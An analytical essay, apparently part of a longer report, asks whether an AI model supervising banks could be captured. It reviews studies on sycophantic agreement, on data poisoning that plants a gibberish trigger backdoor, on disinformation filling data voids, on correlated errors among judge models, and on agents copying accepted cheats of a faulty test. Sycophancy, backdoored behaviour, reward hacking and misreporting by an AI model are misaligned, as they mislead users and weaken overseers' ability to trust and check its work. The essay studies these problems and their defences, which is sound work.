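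A sycophantic adviser can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, and let some of them discuss their choice with an AI model first. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's initial leaning than one that didn't. Yet the conversations moved people away from that leaning on average, probably because the model also raised points they had overlooked. About 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. The benefit shrank when Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic.

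A bank that tells a steward its loans are safe is like a user who tells an AI adviser which way they lean. The steward might raise more arguments for the bank's view than against it and still reach a better decision than an official with no help. But an adviser's user makes the final decision and can discount its flattery, whereas a steward's slant would directly affect its decisions.

The source of sycophancy affects how a developer might prevent it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved agreement, such as agreeing with a correct claim, from undeserved agreement. They then examined three collections of human ratings. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second and only 1.5 in the third,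 which drew its raters from five countries and aimed to capture diverse values. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

These results suggest that training a model on people's ratings does not always make it flatter users, and that the choice of raters matters. They also make it harder to blame OpenAI's problem on human nature in general.

Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A steward that kept a long file on each bank might become more agreeable to it, a little like an examiner who has spent years on the premises. The comparison is imperfect because earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, so familiarity with the user does not fully explain the models' behavior.

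Some deference is present before developers train a model on anyone's approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even the base models, which had learned only from text, shifted their answers towards a claim in the question. They seldom abandoned an answer when a user objected, whereas every version with later training did. Better raters might therefore stop a steward from giving way to a bank that complains about a finding, but they would do less to reduce its tendency to believe what the bank wrote in its report.

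### Planted documents and missing ones

An interested party could also try to influence what a model learns from text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that this would require control of a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their training data. The largest model had about 20 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as the smallest.

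With 250 planted documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with only 100 documents. The 250 documents made up just 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Adding more honest text did not dilute their effect, so reading a great deal would not by itself make a steward safe.

This is better evidence of a risk of sabotage than of cognitive capture. Honest documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in the rest of the training data contradicts the planted ones. If 250 documents claimed that mortgage securities are safe, they might have little effect, because the model would also be trained on all the other documents about mortgages. Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour, in which a model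 switched from English to German.

A pro-Russian network called Pravda seems to have tried to change what AI systems say about the world. It had published about 3.6 million articles across 150 web domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 percent of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

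In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) later found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claims and 8 percent cited the network. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. Their own study was small and ran on a single day, and the two audits used different questions, so neither rate is a good estimate of what ordinary users see.

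Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of the network to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. Nearly all of these citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots more generally, it should have appeared in answers to broader questions too.

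This is a reasonable argument that indoctrination did not succeed, but it does not show that the network is harmless. Anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Bank supervision is full of such gaps, because a bank is often the only source on its own loans. A steward might resist false claims about widely covered subjects and still depend on Citigroup for information about the bank itself.

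### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one AI model to grade another because people are slow and expensive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent.

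A judge model can favour a similar model without being loyal to it, because if both would give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark that answer as correct. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have proved that similarity causes the higher marks. They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured these shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On questions about Colombian law, models that both erred picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

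Shared mistakes reduce how much a panel's agreement is worth. If a panel has *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, it provides about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) report similar results for judges on other tasks.

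| What the judges assessed | Judges | Independent votes they were worth |
|---|---|---|
| How one sentence relates to another (Kohli's panel) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Which of two answers is better | 10 | 3.5 |
| Labels for products in online shops | 21 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. If the five house-price models in the earlier example had errors as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, their five forecasts of no crash would give a steward only about as much evidence as two independent forecasts. The chance of a crash would then be about 6 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the models' errors were independent.

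Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes. But he took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so his method would miss a mistake that most people shared. The bankers and officials of 2006 might have scored very well by that method.

### When a teammate cheats

AI systems can also influence one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Under the rules, agents could not write code just to satisfy the tests, but they could stop and report a problem instead. Only 7 percent of agents working alone broke the rules.

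Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but several other models also copied accepted cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

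This looks much like socialisation in an agency. A new examiner learns what her agency tolerates partly from what her colleagues get away with, regardless of the manual. Vaid's agents sometimes wrote that they were copying an approach because past records suggested it was acceptable. The supervisor who told Beim that he "saw the capture set in" within three weeks may have watched something similar.

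The agents differed from the human regulators in several ways, including how long the effect lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. The SEC's reviewers, by contrast, took years to become more critical of their old firms' clients. Dutch supervisors' leniency was also associated with a sense of belonging to the financial sector, and Vaid did not measure anything similar in the agents.

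The agents may also have copied a method rather than a norm, because an accepted cheat gave them working code for a test that honest code could not pass. In one experiment, showing lone agents a cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose code had been accepted made no further difference. Permission also mattered. When Vaid told lone agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example.

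The agents did not need to believe anything false to copy the cheat. Even when the fault in the test was acknowledged in the record, 81 percent of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied it, down from 95 percent. A cognitively captured supervisor thinks the bank's loans are safe, whereas these agents had the fault in their own records. They are closer to the officials at the OTS who let thrifts backdate capital after their own accountants had objected. Their behavior also fits what Nyberg called groupthink.

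In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If an authority ran many copies of a steward and they read each other's work, one copy's bad decision could spread in the same way. Keeping their work separate would prevent this, but the copies could still make the same mistake independently.

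### Defences that researchers have tested

Vaid tried several ways to stop the copying. The results below come from different experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
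| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, with a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

Agents could still copy a cheat after it was caught, because the rejected code stayed in the record. Honest warnings worked much better before the team had accepted a cheat than afterwards. In another experiment, with one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

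If the same holds for a steward, critics should see a bank's proposal before the steward approves it. That would be a reason to publish proposals early and to pay for more than one opposing view. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion about opposed interests in a different way, but they assumed a decision-maker who weighs arguments, whereas Vaid's agents may simply have followed the latest instruction.

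Two changes to the training data had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the total. This made the model only a little less harmful but improved its results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had a second model remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Banks have responded similarly to new rules, by moving to whatever the rules do not cover.

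Using varied judges has helped less than one might hope. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel was worth slightly less, at 1.9 votes. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Cleverer weighting of the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove shared errors.

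*SynthAVE* gives a more favourable result. Its 21 judges, different set-ups of a smaller number of models, did better together than any one did alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of the same one. Variety seems to help, but a panel of 20 may amount to only two or three independent opinions. These panels also used models probably trained on much of the same text. They do not test the stronger remedy Danielsson and Uthemann recommend, which is to train the systems on different data.

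Checks against known answers look more promising. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given. An authority with an answer key could at least have identified the most accurate model.

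Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to correct for each judge's bias towards each model it grades. Vaid suggests that a team should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. For a steward, the closest equivalent to known answers would be records of which borrowers later defaulted, or loan files that an independent inspector had picked at random and checked. The inspector could report within weeks, but defaults may take years to appear.

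We can learn less from the experiments about independent sources of information. Souly and colleagues found that later clean text weakened one planted behaviour, but they did not test whether it could correct a false belief about the world. Alyukov and colleagues propose more support for good journalism and research to fill data voids. That would help a chatbot answer questions about the news, but journalists can seldom see a bank's loan files, so an authority would need the power to collect that information itself.

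### From short tests to a long-serving steward

Most of these experiments lasted for one conversation or one training run. They can show that a route to capture exists, and sometimes that a particular defence fails. If a model gives way after a single objection, a developer has good reason not to trust it to supervise a bank that can object every week. A model that holds its position has passed a much easier test than a steward would face over many years.

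Vaid's agents cheated less once a fresh agent took over, because the models themselves had not changed. A long-serving steward might remember its past decisions, or its developer might train the next version on them, and Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would then have a lasting effect. The experiment by Williams and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since their models became more harmful over repeated rounds of training on approval. Williams and colleagues also tried training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether the harm would grow.

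Slow change would be hard to catch with short tests. If a developer retrained a steward every year, and each version set capital requirements 2 percent lower than the last, a developer who compared each version only with the one before could easily dismiss the difference as noise. After 20 years, a bank that once needed $10 billion of capital would need about $6.7 billion. The developer could detect the drift by keeping the first version and running both on the same old cases. People would still have to decide whether the later version had been captured or had learned something true about risk.

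The tests also mostly leave out an opponent that learns. The simulated users did not study the model between rounds, and the planted documents stayed the same. A bank would have years to discover which reports and complaints worked on a steward, and strong reasons to use them. Researchers could simulate this over many years, with AI models playing the banks. The steward would face more realistic pressure, but the simulated banks might share its blind spots, especially if the same company had trained both.
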